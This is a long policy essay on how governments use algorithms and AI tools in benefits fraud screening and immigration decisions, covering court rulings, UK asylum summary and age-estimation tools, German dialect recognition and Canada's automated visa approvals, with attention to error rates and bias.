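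A cut-off above 0.56 would probably have reduced the number of investigations. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and three months of applications may not be enough to separate a real change from chance. The city also replaced the caseworkers completely during the pilot, so nobody knows how they would have handled the same applications. The city could have compared the two by randomly assigning half of the applications to the caseworkers and half to the model.

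Even so, Amsterdam's process worked in one important respect, because the city measured errors by group on live cases and stopped when the results were bad. The earlier test had suggested that the bias was largely fixed, so a department that relied on such a test would have kept using the model.

### Two rulings on selection by machine

Dutch and European judges have limited how governments may use software to select people. The Dutch case concerned SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which linked records from several public bodies to find possible fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and property. The system gave points for each risk indicator and produced a possible hit when the total passed a cut-off, such as two people who claimed benefits at separate addresses but appeared to live together. After a further check, the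 ministry could issue a "risk report" stating that a person was worth investigating.

A group of civil society organisations challenged the system and won. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify such a system. But they held that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life, because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The state had kept the model and its indicators secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour. It told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree, but the court said it could not verify this.

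The state also pointed out that staff checked for false positives before the state issued a report. The court found this safeguard insufficient, partly because their method for making the final selection was also secret. It also saw a risk that SyRI would make links based on poverty or an immigrant background, because the system relied on risk profiles and could process so much personal data, some of it sensitive. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which the court held was not necessarily disproportionate in itself. The court did not find that discrimination had occurred, and it left open whether the system broke the EU's rule on solely automated decisions.

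Most importantly for this stage, the court held that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life even if no investigation follows, because officials could keep the report for up to two years without telling the person. After this ruling, a government can't easily argue that a secret risk report is just an internal note. But the ruling does not prohibit selection by machine, and the court left room for other legal safeguards to make up for a lack of insight into the model. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

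The European case is *Ligue des droits humains*, the 2022 ruling on air passengers. An EU directive requires national authorities to screen passengers' booking records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Software compares the records with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", profiles that officials draw up from earlier investigations and intelligence. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive, but only on a narrow reading. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), these powers must stay within what is strictly necessary.

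One limit is that authorities may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment process or its criteria "without human intervention or review", according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law. Verfassungsblog calls the passage ambiguous and suggests that it may allow machine learning under very strict conditions. On the narrowest reading, the passage prohibits a system that updates itself while in use, but not one that developers train once, examine and then leave unchanged.

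The Dutch benefits model would have been a borderline case. Staff retrained it periodically, and each round produced a new scorecard listing the indicators and their points. Whether this counts as human review surely depends on whether someone studied each scorecard and could reject it. The nationality indicator disappeared in 2018 because it no longer helped with prediction, which suggests that the people updating the model paid more attention to accuracy than to discrimination.

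The other limit comes from the directive itself, which requires a person to review every match individually, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* notes. This review protects a traveller whose name merely resembles a suspect's, because an officer can compare dates of birth. It protects people less when the match is only a score. At the Dutch benefits office, a person handled every claim the model selected but could not see why the model had selected it, so they could not reject a bad reason. As with visa ratings, the reviewer needs to see the specific facts that led to the flag.

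Neither ruling covers every benefits office, because the European judgment interprets a directive on passenger data and the Dutch one comes from a district court. Both, however, rest on rights that apply much more widely. Public bodies have also been slow to follow them. According to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024), the data protection authority warned that public bodies were still widely using "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminate.

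### Are random checks or tips any better?

Governments can reply that they have to choose whom to investigate somehow, and that the alternatives are worse. Dienst Toeslagen makes the first argument, saying it can't check every claim by hand. It has promised never to use the old model for enforcement again, and by late 2024 it was running a second pilot of a new model for rent benefit.

Efficiency is a strong argument for using a model rather than random selection. In the opening example, 6,500 random checks would find about 130 frauds and investigate 6,370 honest people. To find 1,600 frauds, the office would have to check 80,000 people at random. Even with a much weaker model, which caught 30% of frauds and cleared 90% of honest claimants, 5.8% of flagged claims would be fraudulent, nearly three times the rate under random selection.

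But random checks have advantages that don't show up in those figures. Everyone runs the same risk of being checked, whatever their nationality or income. The office can truthfully say in its letter that it chose the claim by lot, so it accuses nobody. As with visas, random checks also allow a fair comparison between groups.

An office can get much of this benefit by choosing some of its cases at random. If it chose 1,500 of its 6,500 cases this way, it would find about 30 frauds among them instead of roughly 370. The actual loss would be smaller than about 340 frauds, because the office would drop the claims with the lowest scores first. In return, it could estimate the overall fraud rate at between about 1.3% and 2.7%, and learn what kinds of fraud the model misses. Thirty frauds are too few to compare small groups, so the office would need to combine several years of results to do that.

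Tips are harder to defend. They depend on whom people notice and distrust, and a false one can come from a quarrel with a neighbour or a former partner. In the Dutch affair, a tip about one childcare agency could bring all its customers under suspicion. An office shouldn't ignore tips, because they can contain facts that no database holds. But it should record how often they prove right for each group, and hold them to the same standard as a model.

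Amsterdam's results also make it hard to say that caseworkers are generally worse than models. In the city's first test, caseworkers were less biased than the original model against the groups the city was most concerned about, and in the pilot the model found problems at about the same rate as caseworkers had. A city that wants to replace its caseworkers with a model should have to show that the model does better on the city's own live cases.

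How the office treats the people it selects may matter more than how it selects them. When parents in the Dutch childcare sample failed to reply in full, staff sent a reminder to 71 of the 221 whom the model had selected and 14 of the 197 in the comparison group, whom the office had selected largely because their benefits were high. A machine can reasonably choose whom to investigate if the office keeps paying until a person has established the facts, tells the claimant what prompted the check, and doesn't treat an unanswered letter as proof of fraud. If a flag stops payments immediately, the machine has in effect made an adverse decision, and in the opening example it would be wrong about three-quarters of the people affected.

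## May a machine gather and summarise the evidence?

Once an office has decided to examine a case, someone has to establish the facts. In an asylum claim, most of the facts come from an interview that produces a long transcript. An official who relies on a summary of that transcript may never see the fact that decides the case.

Suppose a man says that soldiers arrested him twice, and mentions in passing that his brother belongs to a banned party. The machine's summary includes the arrests but omits the brother's party membership. The official concludes that the arrests were random and unlikely to happen again, so she refuses the claim. Her reasoning is sound given the facts she had, and nobody who reads the refusal letter could tell that the most important fact is missing.

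Translation can do the same with a single word. Persian has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so if an Iranian woman says that her family beat her for loving someone, translation software has to guess that person's sex. If she loved a woman and the software guesses "he", a claim based on her sexuality looks like a family quarrel. A photo match or an age estimate can also settle a case. A photo match did so for the two sisters who lost their refugee status in Canada. A person still makes the determination, but bases it on facts that software has selected or produced.

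### The British pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports small pilots of two tools for asylum officials. One summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other answers questions about an applicant's country by searching the department's country notes and summarising what it finds.

| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
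|---|---|---|
| Dates (2024) | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials using the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials in the comparison group | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Users with doubts | 23% not fully confident in the summaries | 5% not confident in the tool's accuracy |

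The 23-minute saving cut review time by 32%, which implies that officials spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript without a summary and about 49 with one. Officials logged their own times. The survey percentages come from very few people. The 23% who had doubts about the summaries were probably six officials, and the 5% for the search tool were probably two.

Technical specialists read every summary before officials could use it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested how officials work with checked summaries. It couldn't show what happens when an official relies on a faulty one, which is the main risk.

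The evaluation examined decisions, but not in much depth. Reviewers checked a sample from each group and found that similar proportions met the department's quality standard. For the most common nationality, outcomes with the summary tool did not differ significantly from outcomes without it, but the numbers were too small to test every group. Even the overall comparison used small numbers. If officials grant about half of all claims, chance alone could produce a gap of 11 percentage points between 334 cases and 95, so the evaluation could easily have missed the effect of a tool that changed one decision in ten.

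The Home Office also interviewed 11 users of the summary tool, and none felt it had influenced their decisions. That is weak evidence, because people are not good at noticing this kind of influence on themselves. The evaluation recommended monitoring the tools closely during any wider rollout and evaluating them fully afterwards.

### What has happened since the rollout

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that all asylum decision-makers got the search tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. It identifies the underlying model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. On 28 April, the responsible minister told Parliament in one written answer that the summary tool had become operational and in another that it was "not yet fully operational".

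Home Office specialists now check only a sample of the AI summaries of asylum interviews. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports from freedom of information replies that they had checked 203 summaries since the rollout. Of these, 139 passed, 45 (22%) failed, and the other 19 are unexplained. Open Rights Group says the specialists checked 0.3% of all summaries, but this figure seems to rest on an estimated total, because the Home Office hasn't published the actual number.

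The failure rate is more than double the pilot's 9%, but the two checks used different criteria. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. In live use, a summary fails if the specialist finds it unhelpful as an overview of the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a bad score on that question can't make it fail. The man's summary, which left out his brother, could therefore pass as long as everything in it was true and it gave a usable overview.

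Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, the first of those April ministerial answers, said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and the University of London's SOAS, object that caseworkers don't have to check the tools' output against the source. Both statements can be true, since an official can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. But an official who reads the summary first is likely to read the transcript with the summary's version of the story in mind.

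The pilot measured minutes spent reviewing transcripts, so Illingworth argues that officials save time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the record. This slightly overstates the case, because an official who already knows the outline can read 50 pages faster without skipping any, and some users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. Still, officials seem unlikely to save a third of their reading time while reading as carefully as before.

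The claimant could spot an omission most easily. Although claimants may correct the record of their interview, Illingworth writes, they can't see the summary, and officials don't specifically tell them that AI was used. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The low number surely has more to do with how busy caseworkers are than with the quality of the summaries.

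In March 2026, a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that the tools are probably unlawful. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, the opinion stressed that both tools "create new text" for the official instead of just organising the existing sources. No court has endorsed that view. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information as it chooses next year's inspections. The inspectorate had already found that one tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied". The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that it regularly monitors how the tools perform.

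Home Office officials already made many mistakes before they had these tools. ECRE's *AIDA Country Report on the United Kingdom* cites an official audit in which 42% of sampled asylum decisions from the year to May 2025 had significant errors or failed outright. Judges allowed 39.5% of the 14,117 appeals they decided in 2025. A tired official skimming a transcript can also miss the brother, and a summary might remind her of him. But a summary can't add what the interviewer didn't ask about, and the same report says that many problems start in the interview, when officials fail to clarify inconsistencies or establish key facts.

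An appeal might not catch the omission either. Immigration judges are officially allowed to use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise evidence and build timelines, but not to analyse the evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. They can also use it to check whether a draft ruling deals with everything the parties raised, which could help the man if his lawyer has mentioned the brother. If the lawyer hasn't, and the judge's summary also leaves the brother out, the appeal repeats the original omission.

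### Dialect recognition in Germany

Some software produces new evidence. Germany's asylum office, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees, has used dialect recognition since 2017 to test where applicants without papers come from. The applicant describes a picture aloud, and the software estimates the probability that the recording is in each of several dialects. In 2018 the German government put the software's success rate for the main Arabic dialects at about 85%.

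An error rate of 15% does more damage than it seems to, for the same reason that most fraud flags are wrong. Suppose 1,000 people say they are from Syria, and 900 are telling the truth. If the software is wrong 15% of the time for everyone, it contradicts 135 of the truthful applicants and 85 of the others. Six in ten of the people it contradicts would then be honest. (The real error rate probably differs between dialects, so this is only a rough guide.)

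Even when the software correctly identifies how someone speaks, that doesn't prove her nationality, and the official needs to know which country she would have to return to. People speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon and Jordan. A Syrian who grew up in the Gulf may sound as if she comes from there, and a child may pick up a parent's accent.

A false mismatch between a refugee's speech and the country she says she is from can lead to the rejection of her whole claim. An official who thinks she lied about her country has little reason to believe her about the bombing of her street, and may assess the danger she would face in the wrong country. An official who gets a mismatch should ask her about it, because she can't respond if he only adds a percentage to the file. If he says that her speech sounded Iraqi, she can explain that her mother is from Baghdad. If he still has doubts, a linguist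 can listen to the recording.

### Facial age estimation in Britain

Britain plans to use software to estimate the age of asylum seekers who say they are children. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026) explains that developers train the software on photographs of people whose ages are known so that it can estimate ages from new photographs. The Home Office is testing the software throughout 2026 and hopes to introduce it at the border in 2027. LBC's *AI face-scanning tool to check age of asylum seekers* reports that the Home Office has awarded a £322,000 contract naming the German company Cognitec as a subcontractor.

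A child whom officials mistake for an adult may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers, and can face detention and forced removal. Jha (2026), in *Classified Before Heard*, therefore treats the age estimate as controlling access to child protection. The opposite mistake can also harm children, by placing an adult in their school or children's home.

Under current rules, officers give people the benefit of the doubt. They may immediately treat someone without valid documents as an adult only if two officers independently judge that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest an age "significantly over 18". Other disputed cases go to a local authority, often for a fuller assessment. The Home Office says officers will still decide and will use the software to test their own judgement.

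According to its guide, even the best systems have an error of about 2.5 years around the ages of 16 to 18. The table shows how an average error of that size would affect the results if the software's cutoff were 18, 21 or 25, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age.

| True age | Estimated at 18 or over | Estimated at 21 or over | Estimated at 25 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
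| 16 | 26% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 17 | 37% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 74% | 37% | 6% |
| 22 | 90% | 62% | 17% |

A threshold of 18 would classify more than a third of 17-year-olds as adults. With a threshold of 25, the software would hardly ever mistake a child for an adult, but it would also fail to recognise most people in their early twenties as adults. Shops can use a high threshold because a customer who looks too young can show a passport, whereas people at the border have their age assessed because they can't show one.

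Cognitec's test results are much worse than those in the table. Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* analysed data that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in April 2026. Cognitec's software classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds in photographs from the American border as adults. Across NIST's four sets of photographs, it classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as over 18, compared with less than a quarter of Eastern European 16-year-olds.

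Lighthouse Reports also obtained a leaked Home Office evaluation of seven companies' software. The best performer, which the article does not name, estimated 17-year-olds at 18 or over on average. For girls from sub-Saharan Africa, the average error was 4.6 years. On the table's assumptions, an error that large would put about one in four 14-year-olds over 18, and 8% of 17-year-olds over 25. A high threshold would therefore protect these girls much less than other children. People from sub-Saharan Africa were also the largest group in age disputes in 2025.

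Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* reports a statement from Cognitec that every algorithm NIST assessed shows such demographic differences, and that its own algorithm's bias is low for its accuracy. Cognitec added that results vary with the images and methods used. Even if so, the Home Office would be using the software on the people for whom it works worst. The leaked report also said that trauma and hard journeys can make people look older, and that this appeared to affect accuracy, though the Home Office had been unable to test it systematically.

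Officers make many mistakes without the software. They assessed 1,885 people as adults in the second half of 2025, and 17% later turned out to be children, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. That is about 320 children, and LBC reported that more people were still waiting for a reassessment. The 17% can't be compared directly with Cognitec's figure, because it is the share of people assessed as adults who were children, not the share of children assessed as adults. For a fair comparison, the Home Office could run the software on photographs of people whose age it later established, and check whether the software made more mistakes than the officers did.

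The direction of the estimate also matters. If two officers think a boy is an adult and the software puts him at 15, that is a good reason to send him for a full assessment. If they are unsure and it puts him at 23, they may feel confident enough to treat him as an adult instead of giving him the benefit of the doubt. When the Home Office announced the contract, its minister presented the technology mainly as a way to catch adults who pose as children. A safer rule would let officials use an estimate to question a finding that someone is an adult, but never to support one. Some adults would then spend longer in children's services, which would need separate housing for people whose age is disputed.

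### Language models as immigration officers

Summaries and estimates leave the judgement of the applicant to an official, but researchers have also tested language models on making that judgement. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) asked versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024 to act as American immigration officers. They gave each model 10,000 pairs of invented immigrants and had it choose one of each pair to admit. The profiles varied in nine ways, including education, job plans, country of origin and reason for applying. They then compared the models' choices with those people had made in an earlier experiment of the same design.

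The models' choices mostly matched people's, with a firm job offer counting most in a person's favour. GPT-4 was about 16 percentage points more likely to choose someone fleeing persecution than someone joining family, compared with about 12 for people. But GPT-4 rejected nearly everyone who had once entered the United States without permission, while people were 28.7% less likely to choose them and GPT-3.5 was 34.7% less likely. That would be a serious flaw in an asylum system, because many refugees have no lawful way in. Under certain conditions, the Refugee Convention forbids states to penalise refugees for illegal entry.

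Mao and Zhao also found that the models showed stereotypes and biases about nationality and favoured privileged groups, despite safeguards against discrimination. They regard the models as consistent, partly because every one of the 10,000 replies named one of the two cases, but that shows only that the models followed the instruction. On one pair, GPT-3.5 chose a childcare worker from the Philippines who spoke fluent English, while GPT-4 chose a Chinese gardener because the childcare worker had once entered illegally. An office that upgraded from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 could therefore change its policy without anyone deciding to.

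These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. The task was also unlike asylum work, because officials don't choose between two refugees, and a list of nine attributes contains no testimony to believe or doubt. A more realistic test would give a current model complete interview transcripts, change only the applicant's nationality, and repeat each case many times.

### How much of the 2018 doubt remains

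Robinson and Vold doubted in 2018 that an algorithm could extract meaning and intent from human statements. That doubt is largely out of date as far as reading is concerned. The Home Office's specialists accepted 91% of the pilot summaries, and the pilot used technology that is no longer new. A current model can find the political opinions in a transcript, compare them with a country note, and draft the case for and against the applicant. The summary tool's failure rate in live use is too high for asylum work, but better models and better instructions will probably reduce it.

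The Refugee Convention protects people with a "well-founded fear" of persecution, but nobody has a reliable set of past cases labelled by whether the fear was well-founded, and software that reads evidence better won't solve that problem. Developers of age-estimation software have photographs of people whose ages are known, which is how NIST can measure the software's errors. Developers of asylum software have only officials' decisions and judges' corrections, because governments rarely learn what happened to the people they sent home. A successful appeal shows that a judge and an official disagreed about the danger, or that new evidence arrived, but it doesn't show who was right.

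Language models also write their mistakes as fluently as everything else. If an applicant has given two different dates for his arrest, a summary might mention only one, so the official doesn't know to ask him about the discrepancy. Or it might include a date he never gave, making him appear to contradict himself.

Someone therefore has to check the summaries, and checking uses up the time that the tool saves. If nobody checks, saving 23 minutes a case gives an office about 38 hours over 100 cases. If 22 of those summaries are faulty, as in the live sample, and we assume that one faulty summary in twenty leads to a wrong refusal (an invented figure), the office gains about 35 hours of staff time for each wrong refusal, a poor exchange when the refusal could send someone back to prison or torture.

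Some checks take less time than rereading everything. The designers could link each sentence of a summary to its source passage, which they left out of the pilot to keep the tool simple. An official could then verify a date in seconds. Links wouldn't reveal omissions, though, because a missing fact has no sentence to click on. To catch omissions, the official could read the transcript first and use the summary only to refresh her memory. The office could also have an interpreter read the summary to the claimant and ask what is missing. This might take ten minutes, or a little under half the time saved.

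## May a machine approve applications if it may not refuse them?

Officials use summaries and age estimates but still make the determination themselves. Canada lets software make part of the determination. Software may approve an application, or part of one, but only an officer may refuse it. The case for this asymmetry rule depends on whom each kind of mistake harms.

If software wrongly approves the woman from Manila, she might work illegally or overstay her visa. Most of that harm falls on the state, which can limit it by questioning her when she lands or by cancelling her visa. A mistaken refusal harms her instead, and she has to find the error and pay to correct it. Most of the reasons for a human decision are also weaker for approvals, since an applicant who gets what she asked for rarely wants a hearing or has anything to appeal.

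The state still has to decide how sure it must be before it lets software approve. Let p be the chance that an application deserves refusal, d the share of such applications that an officer would catch, A the cost of a wrong approval, and R the cost of an officer's review, including the applicant's extra wait. Automatic approval is the better choice when:

p × d × A < R

Suppose a wrong approval costs $5,000, officers catch 60% of bad applications, and a review costs $30 (all invented figures). Software should then approve only applications with less than a 1% chance of deserving refusal. If officers catch only 20%, the limit rises to 3%, because reviews prevent fewer wrong approvals.

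The rule is weaker where a wrong approval harms someone other than the state. A violent man might get a visa to follow his former wife to Toronto, and cancelling the visa later would not undo what he did there. A benefit paid by mistake can become a debt the claimant has to repay. If a programme has limited places, each approval uses up one that another applicant wanted.

### Canada's visitor visa pilot

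IRCC introduced its pilot in 2018, for online visitor visa applications from China and India. McEvenue and Mann list four things the department considered when it chose this caseload. Some applications need only routine checks and little judgement. The stakes are generally lower than for permanent residence or citizenship, and much lower than for a humanitarian application. The number of applications was growing enormously every year. A large caseload that arrives online also gives developers plenty of well-structured data. Only the first two considerations protect applicants, because growing caseloads and plentiful data could also be reasons to automate deportation decisions.

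Developers trained the model on more than 180,000 applications that the Beijing office had decided between January 2015 and December 2017. They looked for combinations of facts that had almost always led officers to approve. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an immigration firm's blog post based largely on government documents, describes the model as a decision tree. It splits applications by a series of either-or questions until each lands in one final group. One group might be people over 40 who own a business and have visited Canada before. If officers had approved 1,990 of the 2,000 past applicants in that group, developers could turn its characteristics into an approval rule. A senior officer reviewed and approved the rules before IRCC used them.

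In the pilot, an application went through these steps:

1. Rules written by officers removed any application with a sign of complexity, such as a child travelling with the applicant.
2. The model's rules sorted the rest into three bins by complexity.
3. Software approved the eligibility of the low-complexity applications.
4. An officer checked whether those applicants were admissible.
5. For everyone else, an officer decided both eligibility and admissibility, without further use of the model.

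When McEvenue and Mann first wrote their paper in 2019, the software had triaged more than 160,000 applications and approved the eligibility of more than 55,000, about a third, without refusing any.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the official documents on the tool, including a review by Canada's National Research Council. The reviewers praised the decision tree for its transparency but recommended trying more complex techniques, such as neural networks. IRCC kept the tree because it is easier to explain. That seems a good choice under the asymmetry rule, because if a simpler model fails to recognise an easy case, the applicant waits for an officer instead of being refused.

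### The 99.5% agreement rate

Each day, officers reviewed a random 10% of the cases the system had processed, and they agreed with its decisions 99.5% of the time. If the sample came from the automatic approvals, officers reviewed about 5,500 of them and disagreed with about 28. At that rate, roughly 275 of the 55,000 approvals would be doubtful. This error rate is quite low for a visitor visa, especially since an officer still screened every applicant for admissibility.

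But a high rate was almost guaranteed, because the developers had built the rules from groups that officers nearly always approved. Other officers were likely to approve nearly everyone in those groups too, so a clerk who approved every file in them without opening it would have scored about as well.

Agreement between the model and officers also doesn't prove that either was right, because the model learned from officers' decisions. If Beijing officers had trusted property owners too much, the model and the officers checking it would probably have made the same mistake. Bellissimo Law Group, an immigration law firm, warned in a brief to Parliament that the decisions used to train the tool may reflect racism and other bias.

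Visitors' behavior after they arrive is better evidence. IRCC feeds the system data about approved visitors who break the terms of their stay, and McEvenue and Mann report that adverse outcomes were very rare among the cases the model processed. This data can reveal wrong approvals but not wrong refusals, because people who were refused visas had no chance to show that they would follow the terms. It can therefore give IRCC a reason to remove a group from the fast lane, but never a reason to add a group that officers have always refused.

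The 99.5% figure also leaves out applicants the tool could have approved but sent to an officer instead. The table compares two invented versions of the tool, each applied to 1,000 applicants, of whom 850 qualify.

| | Strict version | Looser version |
|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically | 100 | 340 |
| Of these, an officer would have refused | 0 | 2 |
| Agreement with officers | 100% | 99.4% |
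| Qualified applicants left for full review | 750 | 512 |

The strict version has the higher agreement rate but leaves 238 more qualified people in the slower queue. A tool could also be stricter with one nationality than with another and still have nearly the same agreement rate for both.

Many applicants whom Canada's tools leave to officers do qualify. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a similar tool for visitor records, which let people already in Canada extend their stay. Officers still approve most of the applications that this tool doesn't class as routine. According to the same page, IRCC routinely checks whether its tools' results are consistent with full human review, which again measures agreement.

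IRCC could learn more by publishing, for each nationality, the share of approved applicants who went through the fast lane, counting those whom officers approved after a full review in the total. It could also mix its daily sample into officers' ordinary workload without marking it, because an officer who knows that software has already approved a file may be inclined to agree.

### What Canada runs now

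In January 2022, IRCC updated the models for China and India and added a third for all other countries, according to its briefing note for the immigration minister, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026). All three work the same way as the pilot. Routine applicants include some people whom Canada had approved for a visit within the previous ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022).

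Canada has since extended automatic approval to several other programmes. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* shows that software handles more of the process in some programmes than in others.

| Type of application | What software may approve | What an officer still decides in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visas, spouses and partners, some work permits | eligibility | admissibility and the final decision |
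| Privately sponsored refugees | the sponsor's part | everything about the refugee, and the final decision |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine (a temporary scheme) | eligibility and the final approval, with admissibility recorded automatically | nothing |
| Electronic travel authorisation | eligibility, admissibility and the final approval | nothing |

Officers wrote all the rules for the programmes in the last three rows, so IRCC does not use machine-learned rules to give anyone a final approval. In the refugee programme, software assesses only the people in Canada who have promised to support the refugee, so it plays no part in judging persecution. But the asymmetry rule fits this programme imperfectly, because the refugee may suffer more than the state does if software wrongly approves a sponsor who can't afford to help.

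IRCC is still adding tools of this kind. Immigration News Canada reported on an impact assessment, released in November 2025, for a model that would approve applicants' eligibility for routine study permit extensions. Students were then waiting 162 days on average.

The government's public statements can obscure this. Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* (2026) quotes the minister's press secretary as saying that "AI plays no role in decision-making on immigration applications". Yet on its own website, IRCC describes approving eligibility as a decision and says that machine learning generates some of the rules. The press secretary's statement is true only if finding someone eligible doesn't count as a decision, even though an applicant's visa can depend on that finding.

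According to Meurrens Law, the Federal Court held in *Luk* (2024) that using algorithms or artificial intelligence to process applications is not in itself procedurally unfair.

Global News reported that immigration cases in the Federal Court rose from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025. Some lawyers partly blame automation, saying that officers spend less time on each file and send refusals made up of stock phrases. One lawyer's client was refused a visitor visa because of her family ties in Canada, although only her partner was Canadian and her children, relatives and friends were all in the Philippines. IRCC denies that technology caused the increase and points to several other factors. The court figures cover every kind of immigration case, so they don't show whether automation contributed. The lawyers are also complaining about how officers refuse applications, often using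 the Chinook spreadsheet program, and not about automatic approvals.

### The EU's planned travel authorisation

The European Union plans to apply the asymmetry rule to travellers who don't need a visa. According to the Government of the Netherlands, people from 59 countries will need an authorisation from the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) for short stays in 30 European countries. Each authorisation will be valid for up to three years.

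Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, software compares each application with police and border databases and with a set of risk indicators. If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation and no person looks at the application. If something matches, which the regulation calls a hit, staff at a central unit check whether it concerns the applicant. An officer in one of the member states then decides. The officer has to assess each applicant individually and may not refuse someone automatically because of a risk indicator.

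ETIAS would therefore approve on less evidence than Canada's visitor visa tool requires. The Canadian tool approves people who resemble earlier successful applicants and sends everyone else to an officer. ETIAS would approve everyone except those with a hit, meaning that their details match a database or a risk indicator. Suppose a puppeteer applies, and few puppeteers have applied before. In Canada she would probably go to an officer, because she fits no group with a long record of approvals. ETIAS would approve her unless she had a hit.

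The looser test is reasonable because the travellers it covers can already enter without any advance check. If ETIAS wrongly approves someone, the EU is in much the same position as before, and a border guard can still turn the person away.

But the smaller group that ETIAS stops would come to the officer with something recorded against them. If the system matches a traveller to a stolen passport, she can answer the hit easily by showing that hers has a different number. A hit on a risk indicator is harder to answer, because the indicators combine characteristics such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation, which she can't disprove if they describe her accurately.

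ETIAS isn't running yet, so nobody can test how often it would stop the wrong people. The EU had planned to start it in the last quarter of 2026, but Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, reported on 14 October that it had no confirmed launch date and that the application portal was not open. The European Commission has not set a new date, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*.

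### Longer waits and more suspicion

Critics of approval-only automation argue that it still harms the people it doesn't approve, because they wait longer and officers may become more suspicious of them. The best evidence on waiting comes from the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023), which examined a related tool that IRCC launched in April 2021 for spouses and partners who apply from inside Canada.

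| | Eligibility approved by software | Eligibility assessed by an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Average processing time | 7.7 months | 9.5 months |
| Applications finalised | 67% | 51% |
| Applications still waiting | 33% | 49% |

The true difference is probably larger than the gap of nearly two months, because the averages appear to cover only finished applications and far more of the officer-assessed ones were unfinished. The tool sent almost all Haitian applicants to officers, and these applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Applicants from India and South Korea had higher automatic approval rates and shorter waits than average.

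IRCC had planned to avoid this by moving staff to the applications that needed an officer. The auditors found that it didn't move enough staff and never monitored whether the tool shortened waits for everyone. IRCC knew that the automatically approved applications were moving ahead, and that officers were leaving the others behind to meet higher targets for admitting permanent residents.

With a target of this kind, approving some people faster can delay others. Suppose an office has 16,000 applications and will admit 10,000 people this year. Software approves the eligibility of 6,000, and officers must assess the other 10,000. If the office takes all the applications in order, about 62.5% of each group get an answer this year. If it finishes the 6,000 first, only 4,000 of the others do, or 40%. The software has refused nobody, but people who need an officer are much less likely to be admitted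 this year. The Canadian targets apply to permanent residents, so visitors don't compete for places, although they do compete for officers' time.

IRCC's main reply is that difficult applications take longer with or without software. In its 2026 briefing note, IRCC suggests that, if pressed, the minister say complexity will always be a key factor in processing times. The Auditor General accepted that conditions in some countries may make applications more complex. But IRCC had not examined how much of the delay this caused, so it couldn't show that Haitians' applications needed twice as long.

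A better reply is that, as with triage, officers can spend the time they save on the other applications. If the visitor visa pilot saved them 20 minutes on each of its 55,000 automatic approvals, they could spend about ten more minutes on each of the other 105,000 applications. Abolishing automatic approval would make waits more equal, but mainly by slowing the easy cases. IRCC agreed with the Auditor General's recommendation that it examine the differences in waiting times and reduce them as far as possible, including by moving enough staff to the applications that officers assess.

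Delay can matter a great deal even for a visitor. Das and colleagues compared IRCC's impact assessment of the visitor visa tool with discussions on Reddit. IRCC had put the tool at Level II, the second-lowest of Canada's four levels, and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". One woman on Reddit wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November and feared that a second refusal would harm their later applications. Others compared official waiting times, which had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. These posts show why a department shouldn't assume that a wait has little effect on someone's family life, although they are not a representative sample and don't show that the tool caused any of the delays.

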